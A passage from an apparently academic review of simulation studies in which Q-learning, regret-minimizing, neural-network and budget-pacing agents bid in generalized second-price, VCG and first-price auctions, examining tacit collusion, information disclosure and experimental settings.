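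*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) also tests Boltzmann exploration, in which a bid's probability rises with its estimated value, so the agent tries clearly bad bids less often. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) never lets the agents' rate of random choices fall below 2 percent. This minimum is probably closer to a live market, where somebody is always experimenting, but it means the agents never settle completely.

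### How much the agent remembers

A situation can be anything the agent can observe and store. If it is the full set of last-round bids, the three-advertiser example has $15^3 = 3{,}375$ situations, and with 15 bids available in each, the table has 50,625 entries. In general, $n$ bidders with $k$ bids each need a table of $k^n \times k$ entries. If the agent remembered two rounds instead of one, the table in the example would need about 171 million entries. With five bidders and 25 bids each, a case in the 2024 paper by Decarolis and colleagues, the table needs about 244 million entries for one round of memory.

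An entry becomes accurate only through repeated updates. The Q-learners in that paper trained for 1.5 million rounds and updated one entry per round, so with five bidders they could have updated at most 0.6 percent of the table. They could still learn good bids for the few situations that recurred often, but punishment happens in situations that seldom occur, where the agents mostly acted on their starting values.

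The obvious remedy is to have the agent remember less. In one variant from the earlier paper by Decarolis and colleagues, the agent conditions only on the last price it paid, which needs at most 240 entries. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* sorts recent average bids and another market variable into four bins each, for 16 situations in all. Binning weakens a collusion test, because an agent that sees only a binned average can't tell which rival raised its bid, and may not notice a small raise at all.

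One round of memory is less restrictive than it seems. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a rich set of situations may substitute for a longer memory. In the earlier turn-taking scheme, for instance, the high-value advertiser could bid 3, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4 in rotation. Nobody pays the top bid, so varying it this way costs nothing, and the others could use it to track whose turn it is. Agents might not discover this signal, however.

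At the other extreme, an agent with no memory has one row of 15 entries. It can't punish a rival, because it can't respond to what happened last round. An agent with $\delta = 0$ can remember a rival's raise but gives no weight to future losses, so threats have no effect on it. Both are good controls, because if bids stay just as low without memory or without foresight, punishment probably wasn't keeping them low.

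### What the agent can learn from one auction

Suppose the bids are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. The middle-value agent takes the second position and earns 2.8. If it sees only its own reward, it learns what a bid of 1.2 earns and can update only the entry for that bid.

If the agent also sees its rivals' bids, it can use the auction rules to work out what its other bids would have earned. Any bid from 0.8 to 1.6 would also have earned 2.8. A bid of 2 or more would have earned 1, and a bid of 0.4 or less would have earned nothing. Tying a rival at 0.6 would have earned 1.4 on average, and tying at 1.8 would have earned 1.9. The agent can therefore update all 15 entries in the row at once, which researchers call synchronous updating. Asynchronous updating changes only the entry for the bid the agent made.

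In the full-information runs of Decarolis and colleagues, the least-updated entry received about 118 updates, averaged over the runs, which is plenty. If each visit to a situation had updated only one of its 15 bids, entries in the rarest situation would have averaged about 8 updates. With a learning rate of 0.1, their starting values would still have had 43 percent of the weight.

A synchronous agent coded from the formula as printed in both Decarolis and colleagues and Rawat gives every hypothetical bid the same future value, taken from the situation that the actual bid produced. That value cancels out when the agent compares two bids, so once the starting values have faded, the discount factor can't affect which bid looks best. To evaluate a bid of 2, the agent should instead use the future value of the situation that a bid of 2 would have produced. The results of Decarolis and colleagues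 change with the discount factor, which suggests that their program did this.

Synchronous updating can also change the outcome the agents reach. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) examine how the learning protocol can lead to either competitive or higher prices. According to *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes shows that synchronous learners in pricing games reach competitive prices, while asynchronous ones do not. That result doesn't carry over directly to GSP agents with memory, which bid lower when they had full information.

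### How the platform's data policy limits the choice

An advertiser can only run an agent whose inputs the search engine supplies. For the three-advertiser example, the options are:

| Agent | Data it needs | Table entries | Updated per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers all bids, updates every bid | Rivals' bids | 50,625 | 15 |
| Remembers all bids, updates one | Rivals' bids | 50,625 | 1 |
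| No memory, updates every bid | Rivals' bids | 15 | 15 |
| Remembers last price paid, updates one | Own price and reward | 240 | 1 |
| No memory, updates one | Own reward | 15 | 1 |

The first three agents were possible on Yahoo, which used to reveal all bids, but are not possible on Google, which keeps them private. Google has also cut back other data. In 2020 it stopped reporting search terms that few users had typed, and in 2021 it began matching keywords to a broader range of queries. Decarolis and colleagues argue that an advertiser may no longer know even what it paid for a given keyword. If so, the fourth agent may not be possible on Google either.

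Their main comparison is between the first and last agents in the table. This fairly represents the two policies they have in mind, but it changes memory and feedback together. An agent with limited information can still have memory, since it can always store its own last bid and reward. A test meant to isolate the effect of data should therefore also run the combinations in between.

Bidders can also see different information. *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets* (Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform whose own autobidder has better information than independent advertisers, and explains why the platform would rather sell the bidding service than the data. A realistic test of that market would mix well-informed and poorly informed agents.

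### Regret-minimizing and mean-based agents

Regret compares what an agent earned with what the best single fixed bid would have earned against the same rival bids:

$$R_T = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b, \text{rivals}_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b_t, \text{rivals}_t)$$

Here $u$ is the profit in one auction. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, call an agent regret-minimizing if its average regret $R_T/T$ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Suppose the rivals always bid 1.8 and 0.6, and the middle-value agent alternates between 0.4 and 1.2. Its profit averages 1.4 per round, while the best fixed bid would have earned 2.8, so its average regret is 1.4.

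The regret formula holds the rivals' bids fixed, so it leaves out any retaliation that a different bid would have provoked. In the low-bid arrangement of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the middle-value agent's regret is 3.4 per round, because a constant bid of 0.8 would have earned 7 against those bids. Regret-minimizing agents therefore can't stay at those bids. If their bids settle at fixed values, they must form a static Nash equilibrium, though it may be a low-revenue one.

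In multiplicative weights, the standard example, the agent gives every bid a weight and picks bids at random in proportion to the weights. After each auction it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the profit the bid would have made. Two bids that earn the same profit keep the same relative weight, so the agent never learns to prefer the truthful one. "Follow the perturbed leader" adds random noise to each bid's past total profit and picks the bid with the highest result. Both methods normally need the rivals' bids, but a variant of multiplicative weights called EXP3 needs only the agent's own rewards.

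Low regret alone doesn't guarantee competition. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two bidders who both value an item at 1 in a first-price auction. Suppose they match each other's bids in every round, bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 in a quarter of the rounds each. Each bidder earns about 0.271 per round, and no fixed bid would have earned more than about 0.27, yet the average price is only 0.46. Agents programmed to follow this schedule, and to switch to an ordinary regret-minimizing algorithm if the other agent departs from it, would still count as regret-minimizing.

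Theorists therefore often use a narrower class, mean-based agents, which almost never pick a bid whose total past payoff is clearly below another's. Formally, there is a number $\gamma$, shrinking to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, such that a bid trailing another by more than $\gamma T$ is chosen with probability at most $\gamma$. Multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate, follow the perturbed leader and EXP3 all qualify. However, Nisan and Zerah (2026) note in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that multiplicative weights is not mean-based if its learning rate declines over time, which is how most people would program it for a run of unknown length.

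They define a broader class of agents, which only have to avoid bids that did worse than some particular alternative in almost every round. They prove that two such agents can't collude in the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues used. Their analysis also shows that memory, a common explanation for why Q-learners can collude, isn't enough, because an agent that runs a separate copy of one of these agents for each remembered situation still belongs to the class. Q-learners differ in having foresight, which lets them turn down a bid that always pays more now.

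Their guarantee excludes only bids that are worse than some alternative whatever the rivals do. The three-advertiser example has no such bids when every advertiser can choose any of the 15. If both rivals bid 3, for instance, every lower bid earns zero. Agents from this class may therefore produce low revenue in a GSP auction without any punishment.

One argument for using regret-minimizing agents is that they resemble real bidders. Kolumbus and Nisan cite two studies of large ad-auction datasets in which bidders' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning.

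### Neural networks and budget controllers

Decarolis and colleagues (2024) also test a small neural network. It takes the last round's bids as input and scores each possible bid. Training raises the scores of the bids that would have earned the most against the rivals. A network of this kind with five bids as inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons has 645 adjustable weights, compared with 244 million table entries. But training requires the rivals' bids to calculate what other bids would have earned. The network also optimizes only for the current auction, so it can't learn to give up profit now for more later.

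Like Q-learning, deep reinforcement learning takes future rewards into account, but it uses a neural network instead of a table. Calvano and colleagues avoided it because it requires many design choices with no clear economic meaning, but it can handle far more realistic problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2018 system at Alibaba that chose one of 100 settings for each advertiser's bidding formula every hour. The system trained on logs of past auctions, so it could work out what other bids would have won. Each agent's reward included the total purchase value of all advertisers as well as its own. Low bids from agents like these couldn't count as tacit collusion, because their designers had built cooperation into the reward.

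Many commercial autobidders work on a different problem, which is to spread a budget over the day. In the version that Rawat simulates, a profit-seeking agent bids

$$b = \frac{v}{1+\mu}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu\, e^{\eta\,(c - B/T)},$$

where $c$ is its latest payment, $B/T$ is its budget per round and $\eta$ is a small step size. When it overspends, $\mu$ rises and its bids fall. An agent with a value of 2 and $\mu = 0.25$ bids 1.6. If it then pays 2 when its budget allows 1.5, and $\eta$ is 0.032, its next bid is about 1.595. A proportional-integral controller does the same job by multiplying the value by a factor and correcting that factor for the current and accumulated gap between planned and actual spending.

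A pacing agent needs only its value, its budget and its spending so far. It doesn't try out bids to see what they earn, and it can't learn that a low bid keeps a rival's bids low. Its bid of 1.6 happens to equal the competitive benchmark for the middle-value advertiser, but a tighter budget would lower it even without collusion. Rawat finds that the better auction format for the seller depends on the kind of agent bidding, so results from Q-learners shouldn't be applied to pacing agents.

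### Settings to report and common faults

These are the main settings in four published tests. The first two columns are from *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, and the third is the five-bidder case in the 2024 paper.

| Setting | GSP, full information | GSP, limited information | GSP, five bidders | Calvano and colleagues, pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate $\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
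| Discount factor $\delta$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Exploration decay $\beta$ | 8.137 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.22 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Maximum rounds | 15 million | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1 billion |
| Table entries | 50,625 | 15 | 244 million | 3,375 |
| Starting values | Random | Random | Random, centred on the bidder's value | Average profit against random rivals |
| Runs | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |

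A report should also give the values, clicks, bid grid, both tie-breaking rules and the test for convergence, and state what each agent observes and whether it may bid above its value.

Starting values can decide the result when the table is too big for the amount of training. In the same auction, the five-bidder Q-learners brought in an average of 98.06 with the starting values in the table, which is above the competitive benchmark of 96, but only 89.67 with better-informed ones, which is below it.

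If entries in an agent's table get too few updates, the solution is to run more rounds or use a smaller table, and counting the updates per entry shows whether this has worked. Calvano and colleagues treat four visits per entry from random exploration as barely sufficient and use about 20 in their main experiment. But at one auction per second, 15 million rounds take 174 days, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 gives a profit 100 rounds away only 0.6 percent of its full weight. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too late to matter for the firm's own objective. It adds that the rivals in these tests all start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and possible actions. These are strong objections to predictions about real firms, but they matter less for a test of what an auction's incentives allow. The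 effect of using identical agents is also easy to check by starting one agent late or giving it different settings.

A coarse bid grid can produce an apparent effect by itself. In the pricing experiment, rounding the competitive price up to the next available step would count as about 12 percent of the way to full collusion. In the GSP example, the middle-value agents with full information settled on 1.2 because it is one step above the low-value advertiser's value of 1, and on a finer grid they again stopped one step above 1. Repeating a run with smaller steps shows which results depend on the grid.

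Ties between equal table entries matter more here than ties between equal bids, because many GSP bids earn exactly the same profit. With limited information, Decarolis and colleagues obtained revenue of 7.86 when agents chose the lowest of the equally good bids, 8.76 when they chose at random, and 10, the competitive benchmark, when they chose the highest. Much of the apparent bid suppression can therefore depend on the tie-breaking rule.

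Q-learning is not generally guaranteed to converge in games, so researchers have to check for convergence afterwards. The usual test requires every agent's preferred bid in every situation to stay the same for 100,000 rounds. Rawat instead measures when average revenue stays within 5 percent of its final level, which could happen while individual bids are still changing. A run can pass even the stricter test simply because exploration has ended and nothing is left to change the Q-table. Calvano and colleagues therefore also calculated each agent's best response to its rival's final strategy. In their main experiment, both agents were playing best responses in about half the runs, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 percent. Some researchers drop runs that fail to converge, and they should report how many. For regret-minimizing agents, whose bids may never settle, Kolumbus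 and Nisan study the long-run distribution of bids instead of a final set.

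## What Q-learning agents did in simulated GSP and VCG auctions

Most of the direct evidence on Q-learners in position auctions comes from Decarolis and colleagues. Their 2024 paper tested the same kind of agent in six auctions, under both GSP and VCG. *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation* focused on the three-advertiser example and varied what the agents could see. In both papers, they conclude that algorithms tend to keep bids low. The results in the second paper support this fairly consistently, but in the first, revenue with the standard agents exceeded the competitive benchmark in half of the GSP auctions.

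### Six GSP auctions

The agents in the 2024 paper stored every bid from the last round but updated only the Q-table entry for the bid they made. They trained for 1.5 million rounds, and each experiment had 50 runs. The last three auctions below come from earlier theoretical papers on GSP.

| Auction | Values per click | Clicks per position | Possible bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 2, 1 | 2 | 15, from 0.2 to 3 |
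| Three advertisers | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 2 | 29, from 0.2 to 3 |
| Five advertisers | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 20, 10, 5, 2 | 25, from 0.2 to 5 |
| Four advertisers | 100, 90, 60, 30 | 4, 2, 1 | 17, from 20 to 100 |
| Steep clicks | 15, 10, 5 | 100, 3, 1 | 27, from 2 to 15 |
| Close values | 16, 15, 14 | 3, 2, 1 | 23, from 5 to 16 |

In the steep-clicks and close-values auctions there are as many positions as advertisers, so the lowest bidder gets the bottom position for free.

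The next table shows the results, with bids averaged over the runs and listed in order of the advertisers' values. A run counts as efficient if its final bids are in the same order as the values. The random-bids column is a separate calculation of the average revenue if every agent picked its bids at random from the grid.

| Auction | Revenue | Benchmark | Random bids | Efficient runs | Runs at Nash equilibrium | Final bids |
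|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 1.3 | 2 | 2.2 | 100% | 100% | 1.87, 0.65 |
| Three advertisers | 9.15 | 10 | 9.8 | 98% | 100% | 2.22, 1.66, 0.90 |
| Five advertisers | 98.06 | 96 | 105 | 93% | 87.5% | 3.90, 3.16, 2.45, 1.64, 0.87 |
| Four advertisers | 403.6 | 390 | 412 | 80% | 55% | 74.1, 66.7, 48.3, 24.8 |
| Steep clicks | 884.7 | 990 | 865 | 100% | 100% | 11.8, 8.7, 4.4 |
| Close values | 52.36 | 43 | 46.8 | 40% | 0% | 11.7, 10.6, 10.3 |

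With one position, GSP is the Vickrey auction, so bidding its value is a dominant strategy for each agent. If both had done so, revenue would have been 2, but it was only 1.3. The winner bid 1.87 on average, close to its value of 2. The loser, whose bid sets the price, averaged 0.65 instead of its value of 1. But every losing bid earns the loser nothing, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If it chose at random among the five bids from 0.2 to 1, it would average 0.6 and revenue would be 1.2. Revenue of 1.3 therefore doesn't require the loser to bid strategically.

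Revenue exceeded the benchmark in three auctions (98.06 against 96, 403.6 against 390 and 52.36 against 43), but random bids would also have exceeded it in those auctions. With four and five advertisers, revenue fell between what random bids would produce and the benchmark. The agents had clearly learned something, since most runs put the ads in the right order, but this is roughly the result one would expect from agents that hadn't finished learning. The table for four advertisers has about 1.4 million entries, so 1.5 million rounds allow roughly one update per entry, and the five-advertiser table is far larger.

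The starting values may have made this worse. Decarolis and colleagues centred them on each advertiser's value per click, so in the four-advertiser auction they were around 100, 90, 60 and 30. They also scaled profits so that an agent could earn at most 1 per round, which limits its total discounted profit to 20 at a discount factor of 0.95. Every untried bid therefore had an estimated value higher than anything the agent could earn, and the agent would have kept sampling bids for a long time.

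In the close-values auction, no run ended at a Nash equilibrium. At the average bids, the middle-value advertiser earns $2 \times (15 - 10.3) = 9.4$ in second position, but it could drop to the bottom position and get one free click worth 15. An agent that had learned this would not stay in second position. The revenue of 52.36 is therefore evidence of poor learning, and we can infer little about competition from it.

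### Better starting values and longer training

Decarolis and colleagues then tried what they call informed starting values. Each entry in the Q-table starts at the long-run profit its bid would earn if rivals bid at random, as in the pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues. They also ran the GSP auctions for 15 million rounds instead of 1.5 million. The table compares revenues from these runs and from VCG. The 15-million-round column uses the original starting values.

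| Auction | Benchmark | GSP | GSP, informed start | GSP, 15 million rounds | VCG | VCG, informed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 2 | 1.3 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.27 | 1.26 |
| Three advertisers | 10 | 9.15 | 8.99 | 9.74 | 8.76 | 7.50 |
| Five advertisers | 96 | 98.06 | 89.67 | 92.1 | 90.9 | 91.25 |
| Four advertisers | 390 | 403.6 | 370.31 | 352.7 | 348.91 | 364.84 |
| Steep clicks | 990 | 884.7 | 857.28 | 802.87 | 871.24 | 851.39 |
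| Close values | 43 | 52.36 | 39.63 | 41.33 | 37.53 | 40.41 |

With informed starting values, GSP revenue was below the benchmark in all six auctions. Every run was efficient, and every run outside the close-values auction ended at a Nash equilibrium. In the close-values auction, the agents came close to equilibrium. At the average bids, the middle-value advertiser earned about 14.3 and could have earned 15 by dropping to the bottom. This missed gain of 5 percent and the earlier one of more than half count the same in the Nash column, so the size of the missed gain is also worth reporting.

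The 15-million-round runs used three sets of starting values in each auction, for 18 combinations in all. Revenue was below the benchmark in every combination except the three-advertiser auction with random starting values, where it was 10.07. However, the 95 percent confidence interval contains the benchmark in seven combinations, including all three from the three-advertiser auction. The evidence of a shortfall is solid for the one-position, four-advertiser and steep-clicks auctions, where every interval lies below the benchmark.

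In the longer runs, revenue fell in the four larger or more difficult auctions but rose in the two smallest, from 1.3 to 1.57 and from 9.15 to 9.74. Decarolis and colleagues summarise these results by saying that revenue decreased. The confidence intervals for the two increases overlap slightly, so the increases may be noise, but they don't suggest that agents in small auctions keep lowering their bids as they learn more.

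When only one of the five agents had informed starting values, revenue ranged from 88.9 to 97.81, depending on which agent it was. Revenue was lowest when the informed agent was the advertiser with a value of 3, and was then about the same as when all five agents were informed. The highest-value advertiser earned 35.65 per round when it was informed, and between 28.37 and 33.45 when a rival was informed instead. So an advertiser gains from starting with better estimates, and one informed agent can be enough to lower the search engine's revenue.

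The 2024 paper's small neural networks are a useful comparison because they don't account for future rewards, so the prospect of a rival's response can't keep their bids low. Revenue was still below the benchmark in four of the six auctions: 90.82 with five advertisers, 344.30 with four, 827.23 with steep clicks and 37.59 with close values. In every auction, at least 94 percent of the networks' runs ended at a Nash equilibrium. They had evidently reached some of the many low-revenue static equilibria, which don't require threats.

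In the other two auctions, the networks brought in 2.07 and 10.46. The lowest-value advertiser bid slightly above its value in both, with average bids of 1.04 and 1.08. Overbidding costs an agent nothing as long as it keeps losing, but it raises the price for the advertiser ranked above it.

### The same agents under VCG

Truthful bids under VCG would bring in the same revenue as the competitive benchmark. The Q-learners fell short of that in all six auctions, with either set of starting values. They still responded to the change of auction. These are the average bids in the five-advertiser auction with informed starting values:

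| Value per click | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP benchmark bid | above 3.15 | 3.15 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Agents' GSP bids | 3.84 | 2.99 | 2.21 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Agents' VCG bids | 4.87 | 3.86 | 2.84 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

Under VCG, the top four advertisers bid within about 5 percent of their values, and the fifth advertiser bid 12 percent below its value. Under GSP, all five bid much lower. The informed starting values already favored truthful bids under VCG, because a truthful bid earns the most against rivals that bid at random. But agents with the original starting values, which were the same for both auctions, also bid higher under VCG. For example, the advertiser with a value of 4 bid an average of 3.73 under VCG and 3.16 under GSP. The informed agents' second and third bids under GSP were within about 5 percent of the benchmark, but their lowest bid was far below it.

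Despite the large difference in bids, the two auctions brought in almost the same revenue, 91.25 under VCG and 89.67 under GSP. GSP never charges less than VCG for the same set of bids, so VCG can match GSP's revenue only if advertisers bid higher. They did so with five advertisers, but with three they bid almost the same in both auctions. The second and third bids averaged 1.49 and 0.78 under GSP and 1.52 and 0.73 under VCG, and revenue was 8.99 under GSP and 7.50 under VCG. The middle-value advertiser bid about a quarter below its true value under VCG, even though VCG gives it no immediate reason to do so.

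VCG raised less revenue than GSP in ten of the twelve comparisons, but some of the gaps are too small to mean much. The one-position auction shows this, because GSP and VCG have identical rules there, yet their reported revenues differ by 0.03 with one set of starting values and 0.08 with the other. The 1.5 percent gap in the steep-clicks auction is within the confidence intervals too.

VCG raised more revenue than GSP in two cases, both with informed starting values. In the five-advertiser auction, the difference is small but the confidence intervals don't overlap. With close values, VCG averaged 40.41 against 39.63 for GSP, but its interval runs from about 31 to 50, which is too wide to rank the two auctions. Decarolis and colleagues conclude that VCG revenue is either close to GSP revenue or lower, which is a fair reading of the results. The experiments don't support the idea that a truthful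 auction would bring revenue from learning agents up to the benchmark.

### Hiding rivals' bids

*Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation* returns to the three-advertiser example with 15 possible bids. It compares full-information agents, which remember the last round and update their estimated value of every bid, with memoryless agents that see only their own reward. Each result below is an average over the 50 runs by Decarolis and colleagues, excluding the very few that didn't converge.

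| Auction and data | Final bids | Profits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP, full information | 2.03, 1.2, 0.6 | 9, 2.8, 0 | 7.2 |
| GSP, limited information | 2.22, 1.51, 0.61 | 7.46, 2.78, 0 | 8.76 |
| VCG, full information | 2.53, 1.21, 0.6 | 10.18, 2.8, 0 | 6.02 |
| VCG, limited information | 2.79, 1.94, 0.62 | 7.94, 2.76, 0 | 8.3 |

Hiding rivals' bids from the agents raised revenue by 22 percent under GSP and 38 percent under VCG. In both auctions, nearly all of the increase came from the middle-value advertiser, whose bid sets the price of the top position. Under GSP, it settled on 1.2 in every run with full information, and on 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8 with limited information. Under VCG, which is meant to reward truthful bidding, hiding the bids raised its average bid from 1.21 to 1.94, almost its true value of 2.

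The low-value advertiser never settled on a bid in either information setting. Its bids ranged from 0.2 to 1, all of which earned it nothing, and averaged 0.6, the midpoint. The search engine's income from the second position is therefore largely arbitrary. When Decarolis and colleagues made the agents choose the lowest of several equally good bids, full-information revenue dropped to 6.4, and when the agents chose the highest, it rose to 8. Hiding bids still had an effect under these two rules, of 23 and 25 percent respectively.

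The effect was less stable when the bid grid changed. When the middle-value advertiser had 20 possible bids instead of 15, revenue rose 13 percent, from 7.49 to 8.49. Decarolis and colleagues call these results almost identical to the baseline. The direction is the same, but the effect is only a little more than half as large as in the baseline.

The effect was much larger in the steep-clicks auction. Revenue rose by 82 percent, from 428 with full information to 778 with limited information, still below the benchmark of 990. The top position in this auction gets 100 of the 104 clicks, so revenue is close to 100 times the second-highest bid, which averaged 4.22 with full information and 7.72 with limited information.

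The low-value advertiser's incentives explain the figure of 4.22. It gets one free click at the bottom, worth 5, and would prefer the second position only if that cost less than about 3.3 per click. Bids in this version were whole numbers, so the middle-value advertiser had to bid at least 4 to keep its place. The same reasoning explains the bid of 1.2 in the three-advertiser example. In both auctions, full information let the middle-value advertiser bid about as little as it could without losing its position.

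These revenues are far below those in the 2024 paper, even though the agents there could also remember all bids. After 15 million rounds with random starting values, the earlier agents produced revenue of 10.07 in the three-advertiser auction, compared with 7.2 here. In the steep-clicks auction, the figures are 874 and 428. The bid grids differ, and the 2024 paper's standard learning rate was 0.5 instead of 0.1. The most important difference is probably that the earlier agents updated only the bid they had made.

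Agents seem to need both memory of rivals' bids and updates to every bid to lower revenue substantially. In the three-advertiser auctions, only agents with both features brought revenue down to 7.2. When agents updated every bid but had no memory, revenue was 8.65, about the same as with limited information. Removing foresight had a similar effect, which matters for whether the low bids were collusive. A tester who gives agents only one of the two features could easily conclude that disclosing bids doesn't reduce the search engine's revenue.

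### Why the search engine would rather hide the bids

In the three-advertiser example, the search engine's revenue and the advertisers' profits add up to 19, the most the clicks can be worth, whether or not the agents see their rivals' bids. Hiding the bids therefore wasted no value, but it moved about 1.5 per round from the high-value advertiser to the search engine. The other two advertisers were almost unaffected. The search engine thus recovered more than half of the 2.8 it had lost relative to the benchmark, without changing the auction rules.

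The advertisers would get part of this back if the platform disclosed only the price they had last paid. Agents that remembered this price brought in 7.87 (confidence interval 7.2 to 8.76). The interval is wide and just reaches the one for limited information, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that the platform has a reason to withhold even an advertiser's own prices.

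Google's data policy has moved in this direction. The company stopped reporting an ad's average position in 2019, before the changes of 2020 and 2021, as Decarolis and colleagues note in the first version of their paper (March 2023). Advertisers now see only how often their ads appear at or near the top of the page. Google says it restricted the search-terms report to protect privacy, and Decarolis and colleagues don't dispute that. The simulations show that the platform would profit from such a policy whatever the motive. However, advertisers in the simulations can't respond by moving their budgets elsewhere, which would reduce the gain.

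A platform that hides data can also offer to bid on the advertiser's behalf. In their 2025 paper on search auctions, Decarolis and colleagues report that a platform can use its better information to raise its revenue significantly, at a cost to independent advertisers.

### GSP with identical units

Khezr and Taylor (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-Unit Auction design*, tested six learning algorithms in a different auction also called GSP. The seller offers four, six or eight identical units to six bidders, who want two units each. For each winning bid, the bidder pays the next-highest bid from another bidder. Unlike ad positions, the units don't differ in quality, and each bidder submits two bids instead of one. Bidders' private values for a unit are drawn at random between 0 and 10 for every auction, whereas advertisers in the Decarolis experiments keep the same value throughout.

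The algorithms include Q-learning and several neural-network methods. All of them treat each auction separately, without remembering rivals' past bids or accounting for future profit. The agents therefore can't punish one another, so these experiments test how well they learn to bid, not whether they tacitly collude.

All six algorithms learned to bid below value under GSP. Khezr and Taylor take this as support for the theory that truthful bidding isn't optimal in GSP, but the reward formula weakens that inference. The penalty for losing is 0.01, but as the formula is printed, the penalty for winning a unit at exactly its value is 1, even though the bidder has broken even. This reward favors bidding well below value in any auction where agents might pay close to what they bid.

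Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a neural network's bidding rule in small steps, earned the highest profit in every auction. Q-learning usually ranked in the middle or near the bottom, so results from Q-learners may not apply to the best available agents.

The mix of algorithms also affected which auction raised the most revenue. When all six algorithms competed against each other, GSP raised an average of 17.2, 15.2 and 8.3 for four, six and eight units, less than a pay-as-bid auction in each case. When all six bidders used PPO, GSP raised 19.9, 21.5 and 17.4, more than either the pay-as-bid auction or one in which every winner pays the highest losing bid. Khezr and Taylor call GSP the most stable of the three, which is hard to reconcile with its eight-unit revenue more than doubling when all the bidders used PPO.

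They don't compare revenue with a competitive benchmark, but a rough one can be calculated. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, truthful bidding in a VCG auction of the same units would raise about 23, 26 and 23. Revenue from the PPO agents under GSP was about 13, 17 and 24 percent lower, even though the agents had no way to retaliate against each other. The units were still allocated almost perfectly, with efficiency of at least 97 percent.

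### Newer simulations that borrow from GSP

More recent work often starts from GSP markets but replaces the payment rule. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) uses AuctionNet, a simulated market in which 48 autobidders compete for three positions in a GSP auction. This auction is much more crowded than any of those above. But the paper uses the market only to estimate how likely a bid is to win, then scores each bid as if the winner paid what it had bid. Its results therefore can't show how agents respond to GSP prices.

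*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* is more relevant to the question. Zhao and Berman model two sellers on a site like Amazon. Each seller uses a Q-learning agent that chooses a product price and an ad bid at the same time. The agent sees the rival's last price but not the rival's bid. Some shoppers look only at the sponsored product, and the rest compare everything on the page.

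When a large share of shoppers looked only at the sponsored product, average bids settled well below the competitive level. Sellers passed on some of the savings, so product prices could also fall below their competitive level. If no shoppers behaved this way, the ad was worthless and the agents raised prices instead, to 1.7 compared with a competitive price of 1.47. Low bids reduced the platform's ad revenue but could still leave it better off overall because it also takes a commission on sales, unlike a search engine that earns money only from clicks.

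Amazon uses GSP, but Zhao and Berman simulate a first-price auction for a single ad position. They argue that the difference shouldn't matter much, since neither auction is truthful and algorithms learn to bid low in both. Their argument holds for GSP with several positions. With only one, as in their model, GSP becomes the Vickrey auction, where an agent can't lower its own price by bidding less, as it can in a first-price auction. Some of the low bids might therefore disappear if the simulation used Amazon's rule.

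## Whether a truthful auction makes learning agents truthful

In a Vickrey auction, a truthful bid is at least as good as any other, but a learning agent isn't told this and has to infer it from its profits. Single-item auctions are the easiest setting in which to test whether it can. Two studies compared the Vickrey auction with a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, and got opposite results. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, by Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz, used Q-learners, while Kolumbus and Nisan used multiplicative-weights agents.

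| Study | Bidders' values | Competitive price | Vickrey price | First-price price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banchio and Skrzypacz | 1 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Kolumbus and Nisan | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | about 0.5 |

### Two bidders with equal values

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 experiments of 1 million auctions each. Their two agents chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95 and saw only their own rewards. The agents had no memory, so neither could have punished the other. In the Vickrey auction, both ended up bidding 0.95 every time. In the first-price auction, they settled on much lower bids, which varied widely from run to run.

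The Vickrey auction has a dominant strategy and the first-price auction doesn't, but that can't be the main reason agents learn to bid differently in the two. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this by making the winner pay a mix of its own bid and its rival's. Any such mix removes the dominant strategy, yet the agents still bid competitively when the price was close to the rival's bid, and did so less and less often as the winner's own bid gained weight. Restricting the agents to small changes in their bids made little difference. When the agents started at bids of 0.4, those in the Vickrey auction climbed back to the competitive level, given enough exploration, while those in the first-price auction stayed low.

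They favour the explanation that a first-price winner gains by outbidding its rival by just one step. If both agents bid 0.3, each wins half the time and averages 0.35 per auction. If one then tries 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65. The other now earns nothing, so its estimate for 0.3 falls until it tries other bids and also reaches 0.35, where each averages 0.325. The first agent stopped bidding 0.3 while that bid was still winning half the time, so its estimate for 0.3 is still high. Once its estimate for 0.35 falls below that, it tries going back to 0.3. If the other agent happens to lower its bid at about the same time, they share the item at 0.3 again.

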